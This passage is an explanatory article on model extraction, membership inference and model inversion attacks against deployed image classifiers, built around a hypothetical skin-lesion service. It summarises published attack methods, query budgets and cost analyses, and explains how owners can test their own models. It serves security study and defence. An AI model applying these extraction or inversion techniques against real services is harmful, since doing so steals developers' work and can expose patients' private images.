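# Model extraction and inference attacks on deployed vision models, and how deployment scope affects the risk

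## What a deployed vision model exposes, and to whom

In model extraction and inference attacks, an attacker sends images to a proprietary machine-learning model, as a customer would, and uses its answers to learn secrets about it. Model extraction aims to copy the model, fully or approximately. Inference attacks aim to learn about the images the developer trained it on, which may show patients' bodies or private individuals' faces. Both rely on the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls query access in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Neither requires breaking into a computer.

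### From image to answer

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Suppose a company sells one that sorts close-up photographs of skin lesions into 8 classes, including melanoma and the ordinary mole. The company has 200 training images for each class, 1,600 in all, which is far too few to train a large network from scratch, so it starts from a network that someone else has trained and published.

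The company picks ViT-B, the "Base" size of the vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. In its common form, ViT-B cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers. It adds one extra list that belongs to no patch, then passes all the lists through 12 layers, where they exchange information. The final version of the extra list summarizes the whole image. Its 768 numbers are the image's features, and the network that produces them is the backbone. The backbone has about 86 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The company keeps these weights "frozen", meaning it doesn't change them.

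What the company trains is the head, a single layer that turns features into classes. If $z$ is the list of 768 features, the head computes a score $s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the 8 scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{8} e^{s_j}}$$

That takes 8 × 768 weights plus 8 constants, or 6,152 numbers. They are all the company has added to the public network, and they make up about 0.007% of the finished model's parameters. Developers call this method linear probing. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025) describes it as increasingly popular because it gives good results at low training cost. The alternative, full fine-tuning, also adjusts the backbone. Both methods produce a customised model, meaning one that a developer has adapted to a single task or client.

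A doctor at one of the forty subscribing clinics uploads a photograph and gets back all 8 probabilities, perhaps 0.71 for melanoma, 0.19 for an ordinary mole and 0.10 spread over the other six. This kind of answer is called a soft label. A hard label would be just the word "melanoma", and Raj and Varma note that many real services return only that. An image and its answer together count as one query. The clinics have black-box access, meaning they can send images and read answers but cannot see the deployed model's weights or code. The deployed model is the target model in any attack. Like anyone else, the clinics can also download the same public backbone.

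The model computes an output for any image, not just photographs of skin. A photograph of a bus also yields 8 probabilities that add up to 1. Images like those the developer trained on are in-distribution data, and the bus photograph is out-of-distribution. An attacker without a stock of lesion photographs has to query the model with out-of-distribution images.

### From solving equations to training copies

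Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how much a service's predictions can reveal about its model. They attacked models in their own accounts on Amazon and BigML, two companies that trained models on customers' data and served the predictions online. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which computes a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$ from $d$ input numbers. Rearranging this formula turns each query into a linear equation, $w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, with $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ suitably different queries are enough to solve for the whole model. On Amazon's service, they needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to obtain an exact equivalent of a classifier for handwritten digits. Decision trees on BigML required a different search method and between 1,150 and 4,013 queries. When a service withheld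 the probabilities and returned only labels, the attacks still worked on several kinds of model but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

The head of the lesion classifier is a logistic regression of this sort, in its multi-class form, with the 768 features as input. A whole image network is much harder to solve because its output depends non-linearly on millions of weights. Attackers of image models therefore mostly imitate the target instead of solving equations. They collect images, have the target label them, and train a substitute model on the results. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a classifier with 193 million parameters that its developer had trained on a billion Instagram images. A copy made by imitation is only approximate, and its quality can be measured in two quite different ways.

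### Accuracy and fidelity

Write $\hat f(x)$ for the class that the target ranks highest on image $x$, and $\hat g(x)$ for the substitute's choice. Jagielski and colleagues define, in slightly different notation,

$$\text{accuracy}(g) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\hat g(x) = y\big] \qquad \text{fidelity}(g,f) = \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat g(x) = \hat f(x)\big]$$

where $D$ is a distribution of images and $y$ the true class. In practice both are shares of a test set. Accuracy counts how often the substitute is right. Fidelity, which some papers call agreement, counts how often it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong.

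A copy's accuracy and fidelity differ wherever the target makes mistakes, since a faithful copy has to repeat them. In one experiment by Raj and Varma, the target was a small network that classified everyday pictures into ten classes with 80.74% accuracy. The substitute was more accurate, at 82.97%, yet the two models gave the same answer on only 73.20% of the images. Two models with those accuracies could agree on anything from 63.7% to 97.8% of the test set, so a copy's accuracy is a poor guide to its fidelity.

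Fidelity also depends heavily on the test images. Jagielski and colleagues trained substitutes for a clothing classifier on the same labelled images, varying only the random elements of training. Fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on images altered to cause errors, and 60.2% on random pixels. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which $D$ was used. The limiting case is functional equivalence, where the copy gives the target's answer on every possible input.

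### Four things an attacker may want

MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists avoiding per-query fees as a motive for copying a model. A rival could also sell the copy as its own product. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'*, call this motive theft and distinguish it from reconnaissance, where the copy is used to prepare another attack. A thief wants an accurate copy and benefits if it corrects the original's errors. Fidelity matters more in reconnaissance, because the attacker wants to study those errors. RAND's *Model Extraction* compares such a copy to a training range, where attackers can look for weaknesses before they target the real system.

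An attacker can use a copy of a deployed model to develop adversarial images, which are pictures altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier answers wrongly. A standard method computes how each pixel affects the model's error, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. This computation requires the model's weights, so an attacker with only black-box access cannot run it on the target. The attacker can run it on the copy, and images that fool the copy often fool the target too.

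Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built three medical classifiers, one of them for melanoma, and successfully attacked all three both with and without access to the weights. They expect American insurers to require an algorithm's confirmation of some diagnoses before paying. A clinic could then profit by altering a photograph of a harmless mole so that the algorithm classifies it as cancer. If the clinic instead uploaded a photograph of another patient's melanoma, the insurer could detect the switch by comparing it with the patient's earlier images, because skin photographs, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An adversarially altered photograph would pass that check because it still shows the patient's own skin.

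Other attackers want the weights or the architecture. A competitor may care about the architecture because, according to Jagielski and colleagues, finding a good design and training procedure often costs more than training the final model. For reconnaissance, the true weights would be more useful than any approximation. But for many networks, an attacker who sees only the answers can recover at most a functionally equivalent network, however many queries they make. These networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling every weight and constant going into such a unit and halving every weight coming out leaves the network's answers unchanged, so an attacker can't tell from them which version is deployed.

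In membership inference, an attacker who already holds an image tries to find out whether the developer trained on it, in order to learn something about the person in it. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data is itself the sensitive information. If the lesion classifier's training images came from a skin-cancer clinic, an insurer or employer with a photograph of someone's back might learn that the person had once attended one. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, includes checks for measures against membership inference, model inversion and adversarial examples in its audit toolkit, under *Information security and integrity*.

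In model inversion, the attacker starts without an image and searches for one that the model assigns to a chosen class with the greatest confidence. This is why MITRE's *Invert AI Model* singles out returned confidence scores as the target to exploit. NIST cautions that the result resembles the training images but is not one of them. How much this resemblance matters depends on what a class represents. In a face recogniser, each class is one person, so a typical image of the class is a portrait of that person. In the lesion classifier, a class covers 200 images, probably from many patients.

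An attacker who extracts a copy of a model can use it to run other attacks. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a face recogniser for 40 people. An existing black-box inversion attack on the recogniser needed about 20,600 queries per face, or about 800,000 for all 40. They instead used 41,216 queries to extract a copy and ran the inversion on that, which needed no further queries to the original model. They recovered all 40 faces, and the images looked the same as those obtained from the original.

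### Seven questions about deployment scope

Two companies can deploy identical weights and face very different attackers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for language models, arguing that the interface determines how much an adversary can observe, and that who controls each part of the system differs between a public service and a private installation. For a vision model, seven questions define the deployment scope.

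1. **Who may query it?** Anyone with a browser, anyone with a credit card, or named clients under contract. The lesion classifier has 40 clinics, and every employee with a clinic's password counts.
2. **How many times?** RAND rates extraction as relatively easy where a service has no access controls or query limits. The hypothetical company has set no limit.
3. **With which inputs?** A service might accept only images from a particular camera, or only ones that pass a check for skin. This one accepts any image file.
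4. **For which classes or tasks?** The lesion classifier performs one task with 8 classes. A general-purpose model may handle thousands of classes, or return features that suit any task.
5. **What does it return?** Jagielski and colleagues list five levels: the top label alone, the top label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, all scores, and the raw numbers $s_k$ before conversion into probabilities. The clinics receive all scores.
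6. **Where do the weights sit?** Here they stay on the company's server. A model that ships inside a phone app is open to a more direct kind of theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on such models, cites a success rate of 48.81% for extraction from app packages, or 33.83% counting only unique models.
7. **What did the developer build it from?** In this case a public backbone and 1,600 private images. The habit is common in medicine: Finlayson and colleagues observed in 2018 that nearly all the most successful published systems for medical images were fine-tuned versions of a few public networks. An attacker who guesses the right one starts with most of the target's weights already in hand.

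### The claim that narrow is safer

Much practical advice assumes that narrower answers to these questions mean less risk. In a guide for practitioners, the security company SecureLayer7 writes that if only logged-in, audited callers can reach a model, "the attack surface shrinks sharply". It adds that extraction is a smaller worry for a business that has only lightly fine-tuned somebody else's model. By this reasoning, the lesion classifier should be at lower risk, because forty clinics include fewer potential attackers than the whole internet, 8 classes disclose less than a thousand, and a head of 6,152 parameters hardly seems worth stealing.

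The advice treats whether to customise a model and who can access it as a single choice, but a developer can decide them separately. It could put a customised classifier on an open website, or keep a general-purpose model behind a login for a single client. Attackers also differ in how many queries they need. A query limit that stops someone who needs 40,000 answers to build a copy may not stop an insurer who wants to know whether one photograph was in the training set.

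## Estimating how well a model can be copied from its answers

A company that wants to know how many answers an attacker would need can find out by attacking its own model. The steps are the same as for a real attacker:

1. Collect images, which need no labels.
2. Send each one to the target model and store the answer.
3. Choose a network for the substitute model, usually a public pretrained one, and give it a new head with one output for each of the target's classes.
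4. Train the substitute on the stored images and answers.
5. Run both models on test images that neither has seen, and count how often their top labels match. This share is the fidelity.

Step 4 needs a loss, a number that measures how far the substitute's answers are from the target's. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, use cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. If $p_k(x)$ is the target's probability for class $k$ on image $x$, and $q_k(x)$ is the substitute's, the loss over $N$ queries is

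$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} p_k(x_i)\,\log q_k(x_i)$$

The loss is smallest when the two models give every class the same probability. With hard labels, the attacker sets $p_k$ to 1 for the returned class and 0 for all others. For the photograph that the lesion classifier scored 0.71 for melanoma and 0.19 for an ordinary mole, training on the soft label pulls the substitute towards both numbers, so it also learns how much the lesion resembles a mole. The hard label leaves out that resemblance and pulls the substitute's melanoma probability towards 1.

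Orekondy and colleagues measured how much more accurate a copy becomes when a target with 256 classes returns scores instead of only hard labels. Copies trained on hard labels kept 76% to 84% of the target's accuracy. Copies trained on scores for the top two classes kept 91%, and those trained on scores for the top five kept 96%. Rounding all the probabilities to two decimals barely reduced the copies' accuracy.

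### A hundred digits, then three million photographs

Attacks differ mostly in where the query images come from. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker with hardly any. They had MetaMind, an online service, train a classifier for handwritten digits, which then returned only labels. Their starting stock was 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad or, in a second run, 150 digits from a standard test set. They trained a rough substitute $F$ on the answers and used it to make new images from the old ones:

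$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \text{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial F_c(x)}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the label that the target gave to $x$. The formula shifts every pixel by a small step $\lambda$ in the direction that raises the substitute's score for that class. This is meant to locate the boundaries between classes by exploring the directions in which the answer changes fastest. Each round doubles the number of images, so six rounds turn 100 digits into 6,400. Images of random noise had been useless for training.

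The substitutes were poor copies, with accuracies of 67.0% and 81.2% against about 95% for the target. But Papernot and colleagues wanted adversarial images, and those they made on the two substitutes fooled the target 78.72% and 84.24% of the time. In a further test with traffic signs, a substitute with 60% accuracy was about as useful for making such images as two with 71%. A model that is hard to copy accurately may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks prepared on a rough copy.

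By contrast, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, sent their target models 3.4 million photographs from two public collections, without choosing them to suit the task. From hard labels alone, they copied classifiers of facial expressions, everyday objects and pedestrian crossings in satellite images. The copies reached 93.7%, 98.6% and 99.2% of their targets' accuracy, respectively. Copies trained on a smaller set of relevant images did clearly worse on everyday objects, at 94.4%, and about equally well on the other two tasks.

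Correia-Silva and colleagues also copied Microsoft's commercial emotion-recognition service in four days for $342, and reported that the copy achieved 97.3% of the service's performance. That figure is weaker than it looks because it compares two low accuracies, 35.1% for the service and 34.1% for the copy, and they didn't measure fidelity.

*Knockoff Nets* reduced the number of queries to 60,000. Orekondy and colleagues drew the images at random from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and the targets returned soft labels. For comparison, they also queried each target with its own training images. All percentages below are accuracies, except the overlap.

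| Target's task | Target | Classes also found in ImageNet | Copy from target's own training images | Copy from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 42% | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 1% | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 15% | 74.4% | 66.5% |
| 5 stages of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 0% | 54.3% | 47.7% |

For the bird classifier, about 6,000 in-distribution images produced a slightly better copy than 60,000 images from ImageNet.

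The eye-disease classifier is the closest to the lesion classifier, since it shares no classes with ImageNet. Its copy still reached 82% of the target's accuracy. But guessing among five equally common stages would score 20%, so the copy recovered only about 73% of the target's margin over guessing. The attacker also had some help in all four cases, because the target and copy both used ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer design, and both started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The shared design probably mattered little, because a ResNet-34 copy of a target with a different design, VGG-16, did about as well.

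In their last experiment, Orekondy and colleagues copied a commercial service that returns facial characteristics. The service gives no output for pictures without a face, so they sent only faces, which are easy to find online. With $30 of queries, their copies reached 76% to 82% of its performance. They had no access to the service's test data, so they built test sets from its answers, which they screened by hand. These figures therefore partly measure fidelity.

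### Choosing the next image

An attacker can use earlier answers to choose later queries, usually through active learning, which comes from research on reducing the cost of human labelling. The attacker queries the model with a small random batch of images, trains a substitute on the answers, and searches the unused images for those that are hardest for the substitute to classify. These are typically images whose predicted class would change after a tiny alteration. The attacker then queries a varied selection of them, retrains the substitute and repeats the process.

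The ActiveThief attack (Pal et al., 2020) works this way with unrelated public images. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) collects its results against classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten everyday classes. With hard labels, fidelity was 64% after 10,000 queries, 78% after 30,000 and 85% after 120,000. With soft labels, it reached 77% after 10,000.

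Orekondy and colleagues tried a different method, which learns which categories of image to draw from. When the pool included the bird classifier's training images, 10,000 chosen queries were as effective as 60,000 random ones. With ImageNet alone as the pool, accuracy rose by less than two points on birds and fell on eye disease. The eye-disease classifier gave confident answers to every image, so its confidence did not indicate which images were relevant.

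### Inventing the images

A so-called data-free attack needs no image collection at all. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) and a similar attack called MAZE use a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The attacker trains the generator $G$ and the substitute $S$ against each other. If $T$ and $S$ stand for the raw scores of the target and the substitute, the training objective in *Data-Free Model Extraction* is

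$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,\lVert T(G(z)) - S(G(z)) \rVert_1\,\big]$$

Training adjusts the substitute to shrink the difference between its answers and the target's, and adjusts the generator to enlarge it, so the generator keeps producing images that the substitute gets wrong. To improve the generator, the attacker must know how the target's output changes with each pixel. Computing this exactly requires the target's weights, so the attacker estimates it by sending slightly altered versions of an image and comparing the answers, which multiplies the number of queries.

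Oliynyk and colleagues list an attack that used this method and 20 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 95.5%, and the copy's was 88.1%. DisGUIDE, a 2023 attack, produced a copy with almost the same accuracy from 8 million hard labels. Some services also return an explanation that shows how strongly each pixel affected the answer. *MEGEX* (2021) uses these explanations instead of the estimates, and in the same list it reached 90.4% with 10 million queries. A company that adds explanations to win doctors' trust therefore also gives attackers useful information. Still, even a generous query limit would stop an attack that needs millions of answers.

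### 180 attacks on each of three targets

Most of these attacks differ from each other in several ways at once, so their results don't show which factor mattered. Oliynyk and colleagues set out to separate the factors. They trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers as targets, and each returned only hard labels:

- SimpleNet, a network with about 5 million weights, trained from scratch (91.76% accuracy)
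- ResNet-34, with about 21 million weights, trained from scratch (93.61%)
- ResNet-34 again, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet (97.14%)

Against each target they ran 180 attacks, covering every combination of three substitute networks, three sources of images, five query budgets and four ways of choosing queries. The sources were the target's own training images; CINIC-10, a different collection of the same ten classes; and pictures from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, which they prompted with phrases such as "cat photo". These are the fidelities for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch when the substitute was ResNet-18, a smaller pretrained network, and the queries were random:

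| Query images | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's training images | 82.5% | 88.5% | 91.0% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.5% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| Stable Diffusion | 66.3% | 69.5% | 73.4% | 76.2% | 77.3% |

The synthetic images are easy to produce, and with active learning, 10,000 of them gave a fidelity of 78.6%. That is somewhat lower than the best data-free attacks achieve, but it took hundreds of times fewer queries. However, the attacker must know what the classes are and have a generator that can draw them. Stable Diffusion can draw cats, but an experiment on CIFAR-10 can't show whether it can draw eight kinds of skin lesion well enough for the attack to work.

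**More accurate targets were easier to copy faithfully.** When substitute and target had the same design and the attacker sent 45,000 of the target's training images, fidelity was 90.6%, 93.5% and 96.8%, just below each target's accuracy. The explanation is that substitutes reproduce correct answers much more reliably than mistakes. If $a$ is the target's accuracy, $c$ the share of its correct answers that the substitute repeats and $w$ the share of its mistakes, then

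$$\text{fidelity} = a\,c + (1-a)\,w$$

For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, $c$ was 98.4% and $w$ only 21.1%, so fidelity was 0.936 × 0.984 + 0.064 × 0.211, or 93.5%. Oliynyk and colleagues call the target's accuracy a bottleneck, though fidelity can exceed it. A ResNet-34 copied SimpleNet with a fidelity of 91.95%, slightly above SimpleNet's own accuracy. More accurate targets also stop being easier to copy when the query images are weak. With 45,000 synthetic images and a ResNet-18 substitute, the most accurate of the three targets was the hardest to copy.

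The low figure for mistakes is probably due to the query images. A network makes few errors on images it trained on, so its answers to them contain few mistakes for a substitute to learn. Consistent with this, the ResNet-18 substitute repeated about 30% of the target's mistakes after training on the target's own training images, and about 43% after training on CINIC-10. An attacker who wants to study a model's errors may do better with images the model did not train on.

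SimpleNet has a quarter of the weights of the other targets but wasn't easier to copy. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore suggest judging an attack by the attacker's data and the difficulty of the classification task. However, all three targets performed the same task, so the study couldn't measure how much harder it is to copy a model that performs a more difficult one. With 1,000 queries, ResNet-18 was usually a better substitute than the larger ResNet-34, but ResNet-34 caught up as the number of queries increased.

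**Pretraining helped the attacker more than it protected the target.** The weakest substitute, SimpleNet, was trained from scratch. With 45,000 synthetic images, it reached 68% fidelity against both targets trained from scratch and 51% against the pretrained one. The two pretrained substitutes lost far less fidelity against the pretrained target, or none. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that attackers train the substitute in the same way as the target. For the lesion classifier, that means starting from a public pretrained network, which any attacker would do anyway.

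**Attackers often misjudged how well they had copied the model.** An attacker usually has to test a copy on the same kind of images used to train it. A copy trained on 45,000 synthetic images had a fidelity of 92.9% on synthetic test images, but only 77.3% on real CIFAR-10 images. An attacker using CINIC-10 would have underestimated the copy's fidelity, measuring 77.9% when it was really 89.6%. Synthetic images are easier to classify than the target's usual input, and CINIC-10 images are harder.

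High fidelity didn't guarantee useful adversarial images either. When Oliynyk and colleagues used their substitutes to make such images, at most 16% fooled the target. They suspect their method altered the pictures too little, so the low rate is weak evidence of safety.

### What an attacker could have without any queries

In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute on pictures from an image generator, using the class name in each prompt as the label, before they queried the CIFAR-10 target. With 5,000 hard labels from the target, the substitute reached 81.5% accuracy, compared with the target's 93.9%. Earlier data-free attacks, which rely on millions of queries, were barely better than guessing when limited to so few.

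But their substitute already had 80.6% accuracy before the first query. The 5,000 answers added about one percentage point, and 200,000 answers raised accuracy to 87.9%. Most of the copy's ability came from Stable Diffusion and would have been available to someone with no access to the target. A company that tests its model this way needs a zero-query baseline, the score of the same substitute before it has seen any of the target's answers, to avoid wrongly attributing the copy's accuracy to those answers. Shi and colleagues report accuracy, so their results don't show how much the queries improved fidelity.

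Their results suggest that cutting a model down to a few classes makes it easier to copy, even if the copy is then worth less. With ten classes, 5,000 queries gave a copy with 87% of the target's accuracy. With 100 classes, 150,000 queries gave 76%, and with 200 classes, 200,000 queries gave 71%. The comparison is rough because the images differ as well as the number of classes.

In 2026 some of the most accurate hard-label copies came from solving for a network's weights instead of training a substitute. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports over 98% agreement, but only on tiny networks with 16 units per layer.

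### Setting up the test

The choice of query images can have the largest effect on the result. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 45,000 synthetic images produced a less faithful copy than 1,000 of the target's training images. If the lesion company tested its model with synthetic images alone, it might badly underestimate the risk from its customers, because clinics photograph lesions every day. Restricting access to clinics keeps out people who have only unrelated images, but the clinics themselves have the best query images.

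However, the company shouldn't use its 1,600 training images for the test, because they might overstate what an outsider could do and understate how many of the model's mistakes a copy would repeat. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing each dataset before training any models: 60% for the target, 20% for the attacker's queries and 20% for the final test. To do the same, the lesion company would need to collect new photographs, ideally from a clinic that didn't supply the training data. It should also try public images and synthetic images in separate runs, to cover attackers who have no patients to photograph.

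The query budget should reflect what an attacker could send without attracting attention. A clinic that uploads 50 photographs a day reaches 10,000 in 200 days, while a result that depends on 20 million queries is of little use in judging the risk to a service with forty customers. A single test at 1,000 queries would miss the steep improvement that often follows, so it's better to plot fidelity at several budgets, starting from zero. Random queries can also make the model look safer than it is. Active learning added about five points at 10,000 synthetic images, although at 1,000 or 5,000 it sometimes made the copy worse.

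A badly chosen substitute can make a model seem much harder to copy than it is. With 1,000 of the target's training images, SimpleNet copied the ResNet-34 trained from scratch with 51% fidelity, while the pretrained ResNet-18 copied it with 82.5%. A company that tried only SimpleNet would have concluded that 1,000 answers reveal little. It should try several pretrained networks of different sizes, including the public backbone it used, and report the best result. It must also train the substitutes on exactly what the service returns, because training on hard labels would understate the risk if the service returns all its scores.

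The test images can also make a fidelity score misleading. If the company has 400 of them and measures a fidelity of 85%, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, so small differences between attacks are not meaningful. And if the target labels 70% of the test photographs as ordinary moles, a substitute that always answers "mole" has a fidelity of 70%. Reporting fidelity separately for each class would expose this substitute, because it would never match the target when the target answers "melanoma".

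## Working out whether copying is cheaper than building

A rival who wants a skin-lesion classifier could copy an existing one or build one by collecting photographs, paying experts to label them and training a network. Researchers who study extraction mostly assume that copying costs less. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* and concluded that it often fails. The "labeling oracle" is the target model, which the attacker uses to label images. The attacker still has to find suitable images and pay for each label, so many of the attacker's costs resemble the owner's.

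### The cost inequality

Suppose the attacker sends $N_a$ images, pays $q$ for each answer and spends $c_a$ to obtain each image. The owner trained on $N_o$ images, paid $\ell$ for each label and spent $c_o$ to obtain each image. Copying is cheaper than building when

$$N_a\,(q + c_a) < N_o\,(\ell + c_o)$$

If copying a model takes as many images as building one, and the images cost the same to collect, copying saves money only if an answer from the target model costs less than a human label.

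Shafran and colleagues use CIFAR-10 as an example, with a labelling cost of $2,400. A data-free attack generates its own images, so $c_a$ is zero, but it may need 20 million queries. It saves money only if each query costs less than $2,400 / 20,000,000, or $0.00012. Commercial face-recognition services charge $0.001 or more per call, according to *From Head to Tail* (2025), so the queries would cost at least $20,000. An attack that needs only 3,000 in-distribution images breaks even at $0.80 per query, far more than such services charge. However, this attacker has to collect the images, and each cent spent per image lowers the break-even price by a cent.

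The inequality covers only the cost of data. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) points out that the price of queries leaves out what the attacker spends on training and tuning the substitute. The inequality also treats the copy as equal to the original, but most copies are worse. A fairer comparison would set the cost of copying against the cost of building a model that is only as good as the copy.

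### Why the attacker needs the right images

Shafran and colleagues use line fitting to illustrate the problem. Two exact points determine a straight line, so an attacker who knows that the target is a straight line can query it anywhere. If the function can curve, points from one stretch reveal little about the rest. An image network can curve a great deal, so its outputs for photographs of buses may reveal almost nothing about its behaviour on moles.

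Attackers can often copy a model using unrelated images, as Orekondy and colleagues did with ImageNet photographs. Shafran and colleagues argue that this works because of a property ordinary networks happen to have, and they altered a target model to remove it. The model's answers to out-of-distribution images then carried no useful information about its task, so an attacker with only such images could learn little, however cleverly they chose them. Some deployed defences reject unusual inputs or return misleading answers to them for the same reason. The alteration also made the target less accurate, and it doesn't make unaltered models harder to copy.

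The attack worked with in-distribution images but needed many of them. Against a CIFAR-10 target with 95.54% accuracy, an attacker with 10% of the target's training data, or 5,000 images, got a copy with 79.21% accuracy. The attacker needed half the training data to come within four points of the target, with a copy that reached 92.09%. Some easier tasks required only 5% of the training data.

These figures depend on the substitute model. A pretrained one needs far fewer queries than a small network trained from scratch, and in experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, one reached 89.11% accuracy with 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images. But pretraining reduces $N_o$ as well as $N_a$, because an owner who starts from a public network also needs fewer labelled images; the lesion company, for example, needed only 1,600.

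### Whether the target's answers are better than ordinary labels

Shafran and colleagues also compared three kinds of label for the same images: the target's hard labels, its soft labels (class probabilities), and the true, human-assigned labels. All three were about equally useful to the attacker. If that holds generally, the target is no more useful to an attacker than a team of human labellers, and withholding the probabilities does little to stop copying.

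By contrast, Oliynyk and colleagues cite six papers that compared hard labels with probabilities, and in all six the probabilities produced better copies. In one of them, Atli and colleagues sent a CIFAR-10 classifier 100,000 images unrelated to the task. The copy reached 88.2% accuracy with probabilities and 53.6% with hard labels. *Caliber* (2026) also describes training on full scores as far more sample-efficient than training on hard labels.

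Differences in the attackers' images probably explain most of this disagreement. When an attacker has plenty of in-distribution photographs, the top label is usually correct and contains most of what the substitute needs. If the attacker submits a photograph of a bus, the label "melanoma" is almost useless, but the eight probabilities still give some information about how the network responds to shapes and colours. Shafran and colleagues found that soft labels help attackers who have little data. Hiding the probabilities should therefore hinder an outsider with few lesion photographs more than a clinic with thousands.

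An attacker can also get more out of probabilities than they seem to offer. Modern networks are often overconfident, so the top class gets nearly all the probability and the differences between the other classes almost disappear. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, showed how to bring them back. The method, called temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a number $\tau$ before converting them into probabilities. It seems to require the raw scores, but the logarithm of a probability differs from its raw score only by a constant that is the same for every class, and this constant cancels out. The attacker can therefore compute the softened probabilities directly:

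$$p_k^{(\tau)} = \frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

The lesion classifier gave the photograph a probability of 0.71 for melanoma and 0.19 for an ordinary mole. If the other six classes share the remaining 0.10 equally, setting $\tau = 2$ changes the probabilities to 0.41, 0.21 and about 0.06 for each of the others, so the substitute learns more from the minor classes. An attacker can compute these values from the original probabilities alone, so a service gains almost no protection by returning unrounded probabilities instead of raw scores.

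### Cheap queries against cheap labels

Zhu and colleagues, writing partly in reply to Shafran and colleagues, accept that earlier work exaggerated how cheap extraction is. When they reran the 20-million-query attack, the copy reached 40.61% accuracy, compared with 88.1% in the original results. They then designed a simpler attack using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, favouring categories whose names resembled the target's classes. The target, a CIFAR-10 classifier, had 94.97% accuracy, and the copy reached 94.37%.

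At a labelling cost of $2,400, this attack breaks even at $0.024 per query. At $0.001 per query it would cost $100, so copying would be clearly cheaper than paying people to label the training set. This case favours the attacker, though, because the target returned probabilities and ImageNet contains many dogs, birds and trucks. Choosing categories by name added only 0.37 percentage points over choosing photographs at random, so nearly any ImageNet photographs would have worked. An attacker copying a skin-lesion classifier would find no matching categories in ImageNet.

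Since then, labels have also become cheap. *ACT as Human* (2025) puts the cost of labelling 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at $4,000 by hand, or $0.08 each, and at about $100 with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. GPT-4o labelled about 88% correctly. When people checked the roughly 10% of labels that looked most doubtful, the total cost rose to about $600, and a network trained on the result was less than one percentage point worse than one trained on human labels. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) gives prices of $0.00025 to $0.01 per image for general-purpose models that accept images. For tasks where the label is a box around each object, *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) estimates that automatic labelling costs about a hundred-thousandth of the $0.036 per box that an annotation service charges.

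At these prices, a thief has less reason to copy a classifier of everyday objects, since similar labels are available elsewhere for the same money. General models have been less reliable on specialised images. GPT-4o correctly answered only 69.85% of a set of yes-or-no questions about medical images, compared with about 50% for guessing. Newer models probably do better, so a company should test a current one on its own photographs. If that model diagnoses lesions almost as well as the company's classifier, a thief has little reason to copy the classifier.

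### When only experts can supply the labels

Shafran and colleagues concede that copying may save money when labels require expensive experts, as in medicine. The label price $\ell$ may then be many dollars, while a query still costs cents. Raj, Swaika and colleagues tested this situation in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2024. Their main target model classifies ultrasound images of the gallbladder as normal, benign or malignant. Its training data came from a set of 1,255 images from 218 patients. *Surpassing the Human Accuracy* (2022) explains that researchers collected and annotated this set themselves because hardly any public images existed.

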